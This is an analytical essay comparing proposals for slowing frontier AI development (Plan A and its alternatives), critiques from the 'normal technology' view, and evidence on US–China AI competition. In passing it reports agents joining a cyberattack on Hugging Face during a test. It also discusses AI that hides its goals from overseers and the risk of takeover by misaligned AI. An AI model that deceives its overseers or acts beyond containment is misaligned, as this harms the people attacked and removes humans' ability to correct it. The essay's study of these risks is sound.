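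The deal also covers jobs and war. Fees for compute and robots pay for a citizen's dividend, which Hamamoto says rises from $45,000 for each American adult in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035. People in other countries get an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, which the AI Futures Project considers unfair but politically realistic. The payments begin while about half the population still has work and people therefore still have some bargaining power.

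The countries also limit each other's growth. Alexander points out that if America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase ninefold in ten years. A country could then lose the arms race without anyone breaking the rules on AI.

### Why the slowdown ends

Alexander gives several reasons not to wait until 2100, even if more time makes alignment easier. Agreements break down. The main nuclear arms treaties between America and Russia lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Some chips will probably stay hidden, and a secret project could use them to build a dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade. Better technology will eventually let a university afford the hardware to train such an AI. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are also possible in the meantime, and AI might help prevent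 them.

If the deal has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 72% chance of lasting 11 years but only a 22% chance of lasting 50. Whether another year is worth the risk depends on how much safer that year would make superintelligence. Early in the deal, when researchers know little about alignment, another year is almost certainly worth it. By 2040 it might not be worth it, but only if researchers have made the progress described in the story.

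Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, but the plan has no way of making governments wait. By 2040 they'll have spent five years with AI that can do almost any human job, and some will want more capable AI.

### Plans B, C, D and S

The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with four other things America could do in 2029:

- In Plan B, America sabotages China's AI projects and uses its longer lead for safety.
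- In Plan C, the leading company gives up part of its lead for safety. A stronger version, C+, adds domestic regulation and measures such as export controls.
- In Plan D, companies race at nearly full speed.
- In Plan S, governments halt frontier development for at least a few years.

Eli Lifland estimated how most of these plans would turn out if America attempted them from early 2029. The table, based on Hamamoto's account, also gives the range of five team members' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen. Takeoff here means the time between AI that can automate coding and AI that could take over the world.

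| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures, but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. Most of its advantage comes from making a takeover less likely. If there is no takeover, the chance of a great future is 58% under Plan A and 40% under Plan D. That 18-point gap is much smaller than the 47-point gap in the chance of a takeover. By these figures, campaigning that made Plan A 10 percentage points more likely, at the expense of Plan D, would reduce the overall chance of a takeover by 4.7 points.

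Plan D ranks last because it leaves almost no time for safety, and Plan C leaves slightly more. Kokotajlo asked about a hundred people, about 40% of them from frontier companies, how far ahead the first company to automate AI research would be, and how much of that lead it would give up. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), the typical answer was a three-month lead, with one month of it going to safety. In the story, the leading company does pause, but its competitors catch up and it starts again. The AI Futures Project thinks the safety teams would be too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work.

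Plan B could allow more time, but with a higher risk of war. America combines the work of its main AI companies into one project under the president's control. It invites other countries to join a coalition but won't let them inspect American data centres. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to AI and moving closer to war. A government might also carry out the sabotage without the slowdown, which would be even worse.

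Neither Lifland's table nor his confident conclusion covers Plan S. The AI Futures Project considers even a well-executed Plan B significantly worse than either A or S. The main argument for A over S is that a halt would eventually collapse, and countries would then face the same choice again. Someone more optimistic about how long governments can maintain a halt could reasonably prefer S.

Kokotajlo gives Plan A about a 15% chance of ending in total catastrophe, though he considers every alternative worse. Lifland's table implies a 28% chance of a takeover under Plan A.

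### Whether anyone would choose Plan A

Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo replied that the group aimed for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and hoped others would make the idea more inspiring. This doesn't really answer the objection, but the group more or less agrees with it, as its own estimate of 3–15% shows.

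Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists the common objections and notes that many come in opposite pairs. Some of his answers amount to telling critics that if they're right, they had better start working on an alternative. That is fair to critics who accept that the danger is real. But a plan that can't happen doesn't help them, and time spent on it could go to something more modest.

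A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post raises a more specific political objection. The reader argues that a government would have no reason to make a deal with China unless it believed in superintelligence, and that if it did, it would be unlikely to leave the technology to private companies. Taking over the companies might also be popular with voters. Inspectors could probably check government data centres as easily as private ones, but a takeover would put all of America's frontier AI under the president, the concentration of power that the deal is supposed to prevent.

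Algorism, a website, calls Plan A the best blueprint anyone has published but says the plan's weakest link is people's conduct rather than the technology. The reversibility principle gives governments a reason to keep the deal, because one that breaks it loses its newest chips. That reason is weaker if a government thinks it can win with the chips it has left.

In the follow-up post *Plan A*, Thomas Larsen, who led the AI 2040 project, asks people to write equally detailed scenarios for competing proposals (Larsen, 2026). He thinks plans that nobody has worked through this way are more likely to contain unnoticed contradictions. For instance, it would be useful to see how the case for an American lead holds up when China is free to respond.

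The group has also looked for something America could do alone. Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first, starting with something like Plan C+, and then invite China to match the rules. One possible rule would make companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and leave 20% for research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favors a limit on risk, such as less than 1% existential risk per month for companies, enforced by independent assessors.

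A limit of 1% allows a lot of danger. If the total risk were 1% every month, the chance of a catastrophe would be 11% in a year and 70% in ten years. A limit of 0.01% a month would reduce the ten-year figure to about 1%, but nobody can currently measure existential risk that precisely. The post acknowledges that the system would take time to prepare and might be hard to run well.

### Proposals from inside the industry

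Some AI companies and many of their employees also want to be able to slow down together. In June 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro proposed a coordinated pause to let society and alignment research catch up (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Companies would need to verify that their rivals had slowed down, so that nobody could secretly use the pause to get ahead.

In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country could slow things down alone, and they did not call for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had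 talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted the option of slowing down later.

Some signatories went further. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that companies had to coordinate to survive. One obstacle, according to Axios, is that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown could cost many people money, including many who have never thought about superintelligence.

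OpenAI supported the letter, saying the world may at some point need to pace AI. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues for preparing now because companies and governments that wait until they need to slow down may find it impossible, or have to use much worse methods. Barnett and Scher similarly argue for building an off switch before deciding to use it.

Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps, according to the news agency ANI: embedded evaluators, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within an AI company. They could see unreleased models and how much of the company's research is done by AI, which the public can't judge from finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this first step whatever other companies did, but the other two depend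 on competitors and governments. Sam Altman agreed with the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment. Outsiders could later check whether Anthropic and OpenAI kept their promises.

Under Plan A, governments decide the pace. Each regulates its own companies and can see what the others are doing. The employees' letter also relies on governments, but it asks for the means to slow down and leaves the decision to use them for later. Amodei starts with companies. Evaluators can tell a company it is moving too fast, but the company still decides whether to slow down unless they can make it stop.

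Plan A's slowdown starts before AI has fully automated AI research, and it ends when people are confident that AI is aligned. Amodei would limit a slowdown to the size of the democracies' lead, so it could end before the safety work was finished if China was about to overtake them. The letter is about AI systems that design their successors faster than anyone can understand or control them, which is a reason to slow down but doesn't establish when to start.

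An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, has a more definite trigger for a pause. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, pause if a model fails, and resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. The pause could be voluntary, part of an agreement between developers, or a legal requirement. In another version, one auditor tests several companies' models, and all of them pause if any model fails. Embedded evaluators could do that auditor's job, provided the companies agreed on the tests beforehand.

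Amodei's limit may also be too strict. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing America would slow China too. Suppose America is eight months ahead and halves its speed. If China continues at full speed, it catches up in 16 months. If China slows to three-quarters of its former speed because it has less to copy, it takes 32 months. America could then slow down for twice as long without any agreement before losing its lead.

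### Whether publishing research helps reckless developers

MIRI's treaty would ban research into better training methods, whereas Plan A would publish it, which could help the people the deal is meant to stop. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's *AI 2040* thread points out that total transparency is in some ways the opposite of protecting AI companies from hackers, and that it can't be undone. The commenter thinks that if there are good arguments for both transparency and security, it would be wiser to choose a policy that people can change later.

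The AI Futures Project relies on chips to limit the damage. A terrorist group that knows how to train a frontier model still can't train one without a huge data centre, and the Consortium knows where nearly all the large ones are. This argument seems convincing for terrorists but less so for governments. Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. If the world has 280 million H100 equivalents, the other 1.5% comes to about 4 million, while MIRI's treaty would allow nobody more than 16 outside a monitored site.

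A secret project with that much compute would fall behind the public ones if both used the same methods. It could catch up by finding a much more efficient algorithm, perhaps by combining ideas that others had published. In the LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's post, a defender of the plan replies that such leaps are rare at low levels of compute, and asks why Plan A would make them more likely. Publication might, because researchers could build on each other's results, and so might expert-level AI researchers. The Consortium could try to prevent the publication of efficiency research and the use of AI researchers for it, but it would then have to decide which results were too dangerous to publish, and the transparency would no longer be total.

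Keeping research secret would make it easier for companies to hide unsafe methods or a model's secret loyalties, and would lead safety researchers to repeat each other's mistakes. A compromise might be for companies to show all their research to inspectors and rival governments but publish only some of it. That would still make it hard to cheat on the agreement, but it would protect less against concentrated power than full publication, because ordinary people would have to trust their governments to check the research.

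### Whether the plan should end in superintelligence

People who don't want superintelligence at all have the opposite complaint, that Plan A only delays it. In the comments on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, one reader describes handing over to AI in barely more than a decade as "indescribably abhorrent" and asks why campaigners don't use the growing public concern to get Plan S instead. The reply is that a deal against all AI progress can't last for millennia. But such a deal could be better than Plan A without lasting that long, because another fifty years might be enough to learn whether alignment is possible, or to let more of the world decide whether it wants superintelligence.

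In Alexander's account, the handover comes before superintelligence and has a different purpose. Once people are very confident that their AIs are aligned, they give the AIs control of things like nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders still make ordinary policy, but the AIs would refuse to help with a coup or to launch missiles without a reason. After that, he says, there is much less need to hurry, and people should give the AIs until 2100 to make superintelligence safe if they want that long.

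So the plan removes the dangers of a long wait by taking the most dangerous decisions away from humans. This could work very well if the AIs are aligned, but if they aren't, people will have given up the means of correcting their mistake. In 2034 the deal is protected by being reversible, but that protection is gone by 2040 because humans can no longer shut everything down.

Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, says this disagreement has spread to the AI companies. Executives elsewhere criticise Anthropic for what they say is its view, that humanity should give up some decisions to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's Jan Leike rejects the suggestion that AI researchers silently agree on a handover. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in charge, with aligned AIs helping them monitor and contain misaligned ones. This only works if AI doesn't advance too quickly, and Mowshowitz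 notes that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce a limit. Plan A offers a way, but uses the time it gains to prepare for a handover. The only plan Mowshowitz knows of that avoids a handover without being at least as bad as one is not to build superintelligence.

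## Doubting that there is an endgame to plan

The plans for winning the race, halting it or slowing it down all assume that AI could soon become powerful enough to determine the future. Some people reject this assumption and think planning around it wastes effort or does harm. Their views of AI differ. Two Princeton computer scientists expect it to spread about as slowly as electricity did. Critics of the industry think talk of AGI mainly helps the companies that sell AI. Accelerationists expect AI to bring enormous benefits and trust competition to spread them.

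### The assumption in dispute

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts by what they expect advanced AI to do. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever builds superintelligence first can overpower everyone else, as Aschenbrenner expects. Under the extinction doctrine, superintelligence escapes human control, as MIRI expects. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of people's work, perhaps nearly all, but separate countries, an economy and the human race still exist.

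Believers in dominance and believers in extinction agree about how capable AI will become but disagree about whether anyone can control it. Believers in replacement see no endgame because they deny that AI will overturn the basic order of politics and economics. Most of them also expect slow progress, but the paper puts essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei in this group, and both men predict dramatic progress within a few years.

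Amadori and colleagues work for ControlAI and Conjecture, which both warn of extinction. People in the "replacement" group might not choose that name for themselves, and it fits the two Princeton researchers badly because they expect people to keep working and stay in charge.

### AI as normal technology

The Knight First Amendment Institute published Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have large effects, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. But in their view, those effects depend on researchers inventing methods, companies building products with them, people learning to use the products, and organisations and laws adapting. A better model speeds up only some of these steps.

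Electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened. Factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. AI has met similar obstacles. A tool from the software company Epic seemed good at predicting sepsis, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers couldn't let them learn from unlimited crashes, whereas the program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself.

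Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. Alignment researchers tend to assume that very capable AI will become powerful, so they try to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep it from becoming powerful, using audits, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access. They think an AI with bad judgement would fail in a minor job long before anybody trusted it with an important one. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly wouldn't be given more responsibility.

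A deceptive AI might still be trusted with important work, though, since it would behave well in every minor job. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and note that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI to catch it. This seems to dismiss the problem too quickly. Kokotajlo wants a slowdown mainly because an AI could hide its goals until it no longer needs to. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the reply from his group, the AI Futures Project, disputes that control is enough without alignment.

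Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can foresee what lies beyond the next stage, so they don't try to choose a destination. People at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but not for computers. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning the ability to absorb shocks of many kinds. They favor early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, which would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. They also cautiously support releasing models openly, which would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few companies, because then one flaw or one stolen model could affect everybody.

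"AI as Normal Technology" treats races as an old problem with known remedies. Steamboat and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them pay for it. In self-driving cars, Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more careful Waymo. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, since an accident at a power station mostly hurts the country that owns it. But the essay explicitly leaves out military AI, so it doesn't answer Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead or the threat of sabotage in MAIM, which are both about military power.

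### Their replies to critics

Narayanan and Kapoor answered some objections to their view in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Many readers had warmed to that view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor called this a mistake, because they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if models improve quickly. They think the effects depend on how people use AI. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day.

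They declined to describe the world of 2035 or 2045 when the *AI 2027* team asked, replying that such scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. When Scott Alexander wondered why they wrote so little about AI that improves itself, they answered that a better design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as regulation or the need to run experiments. In a footnote, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement, which Amodei now says has begun.

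In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal in his essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepted the argument about jobs but thought the dangers justified extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They grant that slow adoption by organisations doesn't hold attackers back, so their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. They note that software that finds security flaws far faster than people can has been free for years and became a standard tool for defenders.

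Kapoor and Narayanan also say that openly available models are only months behind the best ones. If restrictions gain governments only a few months, they should use that time to protect hospitals, schools and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. That is sensible, but it requires many agencies to do ordinary work well, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this. Governments could agree to these resilience measures much more easily than to Plan A, which critics say they will never accept, but the American government hasn't done much to carry them out so far.

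### Who gains from talk of AGI

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, focuses more on the present effects of talk about AGI than on how fast AI will spread. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If AGI offers the best chance of solving climate change in the long run, as Eric Schmidt has argued, governments needn't worry about the energy that data centres use. If some company is bound to build AGI, governments have an excuse not to regulate. Meanwhile, investors keep paying for computing infrastructure, and nurses and parents lose their say over AI in hospitals and schools to people who know the technology but have little experience of either.

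The vagueness of the goal helps. One agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. AI Now also cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. And it recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which was driven by military ambitions and fear of Japan, cost American taxpayers a billion dollars, and failed by its own standards.

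Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains how such promises last. Ordinary hype usually ends when a product disappoints, but what he calls deep hype is about transforming civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can show that it has failed, and investors can go on believing it. He thinks venture capitalists have used it to present themselves as stewards of humanity's future and democratic oversight as obsolete.

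This describes a company that promises AGI without saying what it is or when it will arrive. *AI 2027* fits the description much less well, because it gave dates and numbers, and its writers later published how far off they were. AI Now says that people who warn of extinction also help the industry by making AI sound all-powerful. The publicity may have that effect, but MIRI's proposed limits on owning AI chips would restrict the industry's sales.

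We also can't tell from motives whether the claims are true, since the companies would profit from talking about superintelligence whether or not it was close. Doubters have motives too. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. But AI Now's point about attention holds even if AGI is near, because a government can prepare for AGI and still ask nurses how a hospital should use AI.

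### Leaving it to competition

Accelerationists also distrust plans based on fear of superintelligence, but they want less regulation, whereas AI Now wants more control over the companies. Their best-known spokesman is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and Amadori and colleagues quote his view that AI is at least as important as electricity. He thinks that if machines did all existing work, goods would become very cheap, people would want new things, and entrepreneurs would hire both people and AI to make them. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he wanted big companies to build AI as fast as they could, but without regulatory protection, and start-ups and open models to compete freely with them.

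His side has a serious argument against central design. Customers can leave a developer that makes a bad choice if others are trying different approaches, but when one authority decides who may train AI, its mistakes apply to everyone. Anyone who captures that authority also controls the technology. Plan A and MIRI's treaty both need such authorities for years. Governments have misjudged how dangerous a technology is before. The United States restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. It later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

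But competition spreads power only among those who can afford to compete. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Open models let more people use AI, but someone who downloads one still can't run a million copies without a data centre. Competition also corrects mistakes only after they happen, so it can't correct the mistake of building a superintelligence that nobody can stop.

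In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who treat AGI as if it would dissolve human institutions and leave only progress, as Andreessen does when he calls AI "our Philosopher's Stone". Markets are institutions too, and they need courts and enforceable contracts, so accelerationists have as much reason as anyone to care what AI does to these institutions.

### Fast models and slow firms

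AI models improved quickly in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests them, estimates how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. By May, METR had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the upper limit of what its tasks can reliably measure.

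Businesses changed much less. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to census figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August. At that rate, it would take almost ten years to reach 80%. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Even in programming, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September.

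Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this slow adoption, but *AI 2027* would lead us to expect roughly the same. In that story, OpenBrain uses its most dangerous model only inside the company, to do AI research, so it makes no difference how slowly insurers or hospitals adopt AI. Slow adoption is therefore good evidence against sudden mass unemployment but weak evidence about loss of control.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is more relevant. According to METR's report that August, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack during a test of their hacking ability. These agents did harm without any customer adopting them, which counts against the claim that risks arise when companies deploy AI rather than develop it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI failed to contain its agents, and that both recommend better containment.

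Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction that AI would not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at raising donations. This makes the prediction look less safe but doesn't refute it, since people often give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already noticed the same weakness in an earlier experiment.

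### Two forecasts of different events

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expected AGI in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 2047. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had given 2029 and his colleague Lifland the early 2030s, dates that sound about twenty years earlier. In an April update written with Halstead, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

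However, Kokotajlo and Lifland's dates are for the full automation of coding, while the institute's are for AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, including law, teaching and management. The institute's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, these experts give AGI roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of arriving by 2050, so their median date would be later.

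Someone could therefore accept both forecasts by expecting AI to automate coding by 2030 and then need another twenty years to master everything else. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead expect AI that can code to speed up AI research, so that superintelligence follows within a few years. Their disagreement with the panel is probably about how long AI will take to get from automating coding to mastering everything else. *AI 2027* overestimated progress in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

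Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't rely on either forecast, because there are no past cases of AGI to calculate the odds from. But a government still has to decide how much to prepare. A government that accepts the panel's figures faces a 40% chance of AGI within 24 years, and the nuclear treaties it might want to copy took years to negotiate.

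## Whether the United States and China are racing for the same goal

How fast a government pursues AGI depends partly on what it thinks its rival is doing. The case for an American lead, the threat of sabotage and Plan A all assume that China wants AGI or superintelligence about as much as America does. The two countries do compete in AI, over chips, customers, researchers and military uses, but they would do so even if both governments thought AGI was impossible.

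For the governments to be racing to AGI, each would also have to want AGI, want it before the other gets it, and give up other things to have it sooner. Companies can race to AGI without their governments doing so, and a government can want to lead in AI without caring much about AGI. The difference matters for any agreement. A country that mainly wants better factories and hospitals loses little by accepting a limit on the largest training runs, while one that wants superintelligence would have to give up its goal.

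### What the American government wants

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration introduced sweeping export controls in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. After that, the belief spread among Washington policymakers that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate for good. Officials who believed this had a strong reason to race for AGI in particular.

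The Trump administration's goal is harder to identify. The race described in its action plan is mostly about winning markets and setting standards. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as saying in November 2026 that America was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence". But his administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, because he thinks "artificial intelligence" is a poor one. He was probably praising existing American AI, not announcing a project to build machines smarter than any human.

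The export controls are the best evidence that America is trying to hold China back, but they don't show that AGI is the goal of the race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how the controls grew. The 2022 rules covered advanced chips and the machines that make them, and forced Japan and the Netherlands to take part. Later rules changed the performance limits and extended the restrictions to many more Chinese companies. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned exports of even the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits.

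Then the administration relaxed the rules. By November 2026 Chinese companies could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, under licence, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, though companies headquartered in America are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. That week, Trump suggested that America could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

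A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought whoever built it would dominate permanently, would probably not sell H200s to its rival. The rules look more like an attempt to stay a generation ahead in a long competition. They are also a compromise between officials who disagree. Bessent had complained the week before about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting some Nvidia chips.

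### What the Chinese government wants

China's published plans put more emphasis on using AI than on inventing AGI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is meant to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets targets of more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet those targets with models somewhat less capable than the best.

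Other official language is more ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators often render this as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that can discuss any subject. The Politburo may have been setting out to build AGI, or it may only have wanted Chinese companies to match ChatGPT, which was then five months old.

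Some Chinese companies are more explicit. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named AGI as the company's main goal in AI in February 2025, when Alibaba planned to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing over three years. Four American companies planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, and Alibaba's planned spending per year is about a tenth of their average. But Alibaba's lower spending isn't good evidence that it is less ambitious, because the United States restricts which chips it can buy.

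The H200 is a better test, because Chinese companies can buy it and have ordered few. Bessent thinks this is because China is building up its own chip industry, which he believes is many years behind. If he is right, China is accepting weaker models now in order to be independent later, which would be an odd choice for a government racing to AGI. But Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad until the new rule, so they may not have needed H200s. And even a government racing to AGI might not want to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

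An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that Washington is wrong to see Chinese AI as a single state effort. ByteDance competes for consumers in China with its chatbot Doubao, which has more than 100 million daily users. Zhipu gets over 60% of its revenue from helping businesses deploy AI, and MiniMax gets about 70% from selling access to its models abroad. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models to bring customers to its cloud business, while DeepSeek publishes its models to attract researchers.

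This variety is good evidence against a central project like the one in *AI 2027*, where the government gathers its best researchers around one company. It is weaker evidence against a race to AGI, because the American companies that openly pursue AGI also depend on revenue from subscriptions, advertising and cloud computing, and compete with one another.

The Cairo Review adds that China's leading developers are civilian companies with few or no military ties. China's army is still interested in AI, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that it wants to use the technology to make decisions faster and act before an enemy does. Systems far short of AGI could provide much of that speed.

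The public evidence fits a government that wants AI throughout its economy and army and would welcome AGI, but hasn't reorganised the country to get it first. A secret programme might leave the same evidence. Most Americans, for example, knew nothing of the Manhattan Project until the United States bombed Hiroshima.

### How far behind Chinese models are

China could at least take part in such a race. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Estimates of how far behind it is vary a lot. The Cipher Brief's article puts the gap at two to three months but gives no method, while Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra has put it at six to nine. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks.

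These estimates can differ and all be right if they were made at different times. Suppose Chinese companies release a new model every six months, and each release matches the American models of three months earlier. China would be three months behind on the day of a release and nine months behind just before the next one, because American models will have kept improving.

The size of the gap also depends on the test. A gap in months usually means the time since American models first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Suppose the best American model scores 60 on two tests and the best Chinese model scores 55 on both. If American models took two months to get from 55 to 60 on the first test and eight months on the second, the gap is two months on the first test and eight on the second.

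Distillation can make the gap look smaller than it is, because a distilled model may do well on familiar kinds of questions and worse on new ones. Companies may also hold back their best models, so comparing released models can understate the lead.

A small gap doesn't show what China is aiming for, either. If a company can stay a few months behind the leader at a fraction of the cost, following may be good business. The Cipher Brief's article says Chinese companies usually prefer "good enough" models and compete on price and speed to market. A Chinese company paying the full cost of moving ahead would be better evidence of China's aim, because it would have nobody left to copy.

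### Who promoted the idea of a race

Transformer's article draws on a forthcoming study that its writer carried out with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. They traced how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to get policies they wanted. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on things like facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. He was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

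Military contractors made a similar argument for more spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as America. Alex Karp of Palantir said that either America or its adversaries would own AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one worth $249 million. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

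The study documents who made these arguments, when they made them, and what they stood to gain. It can't show that they were insincere, and Transformer's article acknowledges that some probably believed what they said. Someone who sincerely feared Chinese AI would also have lobbied for a bigger Pentagon budget and then competed for the contracts. Not everyone in the industry benefited, either. The Biden administration used fear of China to justify export controls, which cost Nvidia sales, while the Trump administration used it to justify deregulation.

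People's later statements don't establish their motives either. The Cairo Review essay notes that in 2017 Dario Amodei warned that an AI race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", though he now wants America to lead. The change may be opportunism, or he may have decided that the race was unavoidable. Wang now runs AI at Meta, and in November 2026 he published an essay urging AI researchers to leave the "default path" and warning against handing society over to AI. Internal messages from 2025 would be better evidence of what he believed then.

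Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded two of the research groups that the article says shaped Biden's policy. If this conflict of interest biased the article, it more likely made the article gentler on those groups.

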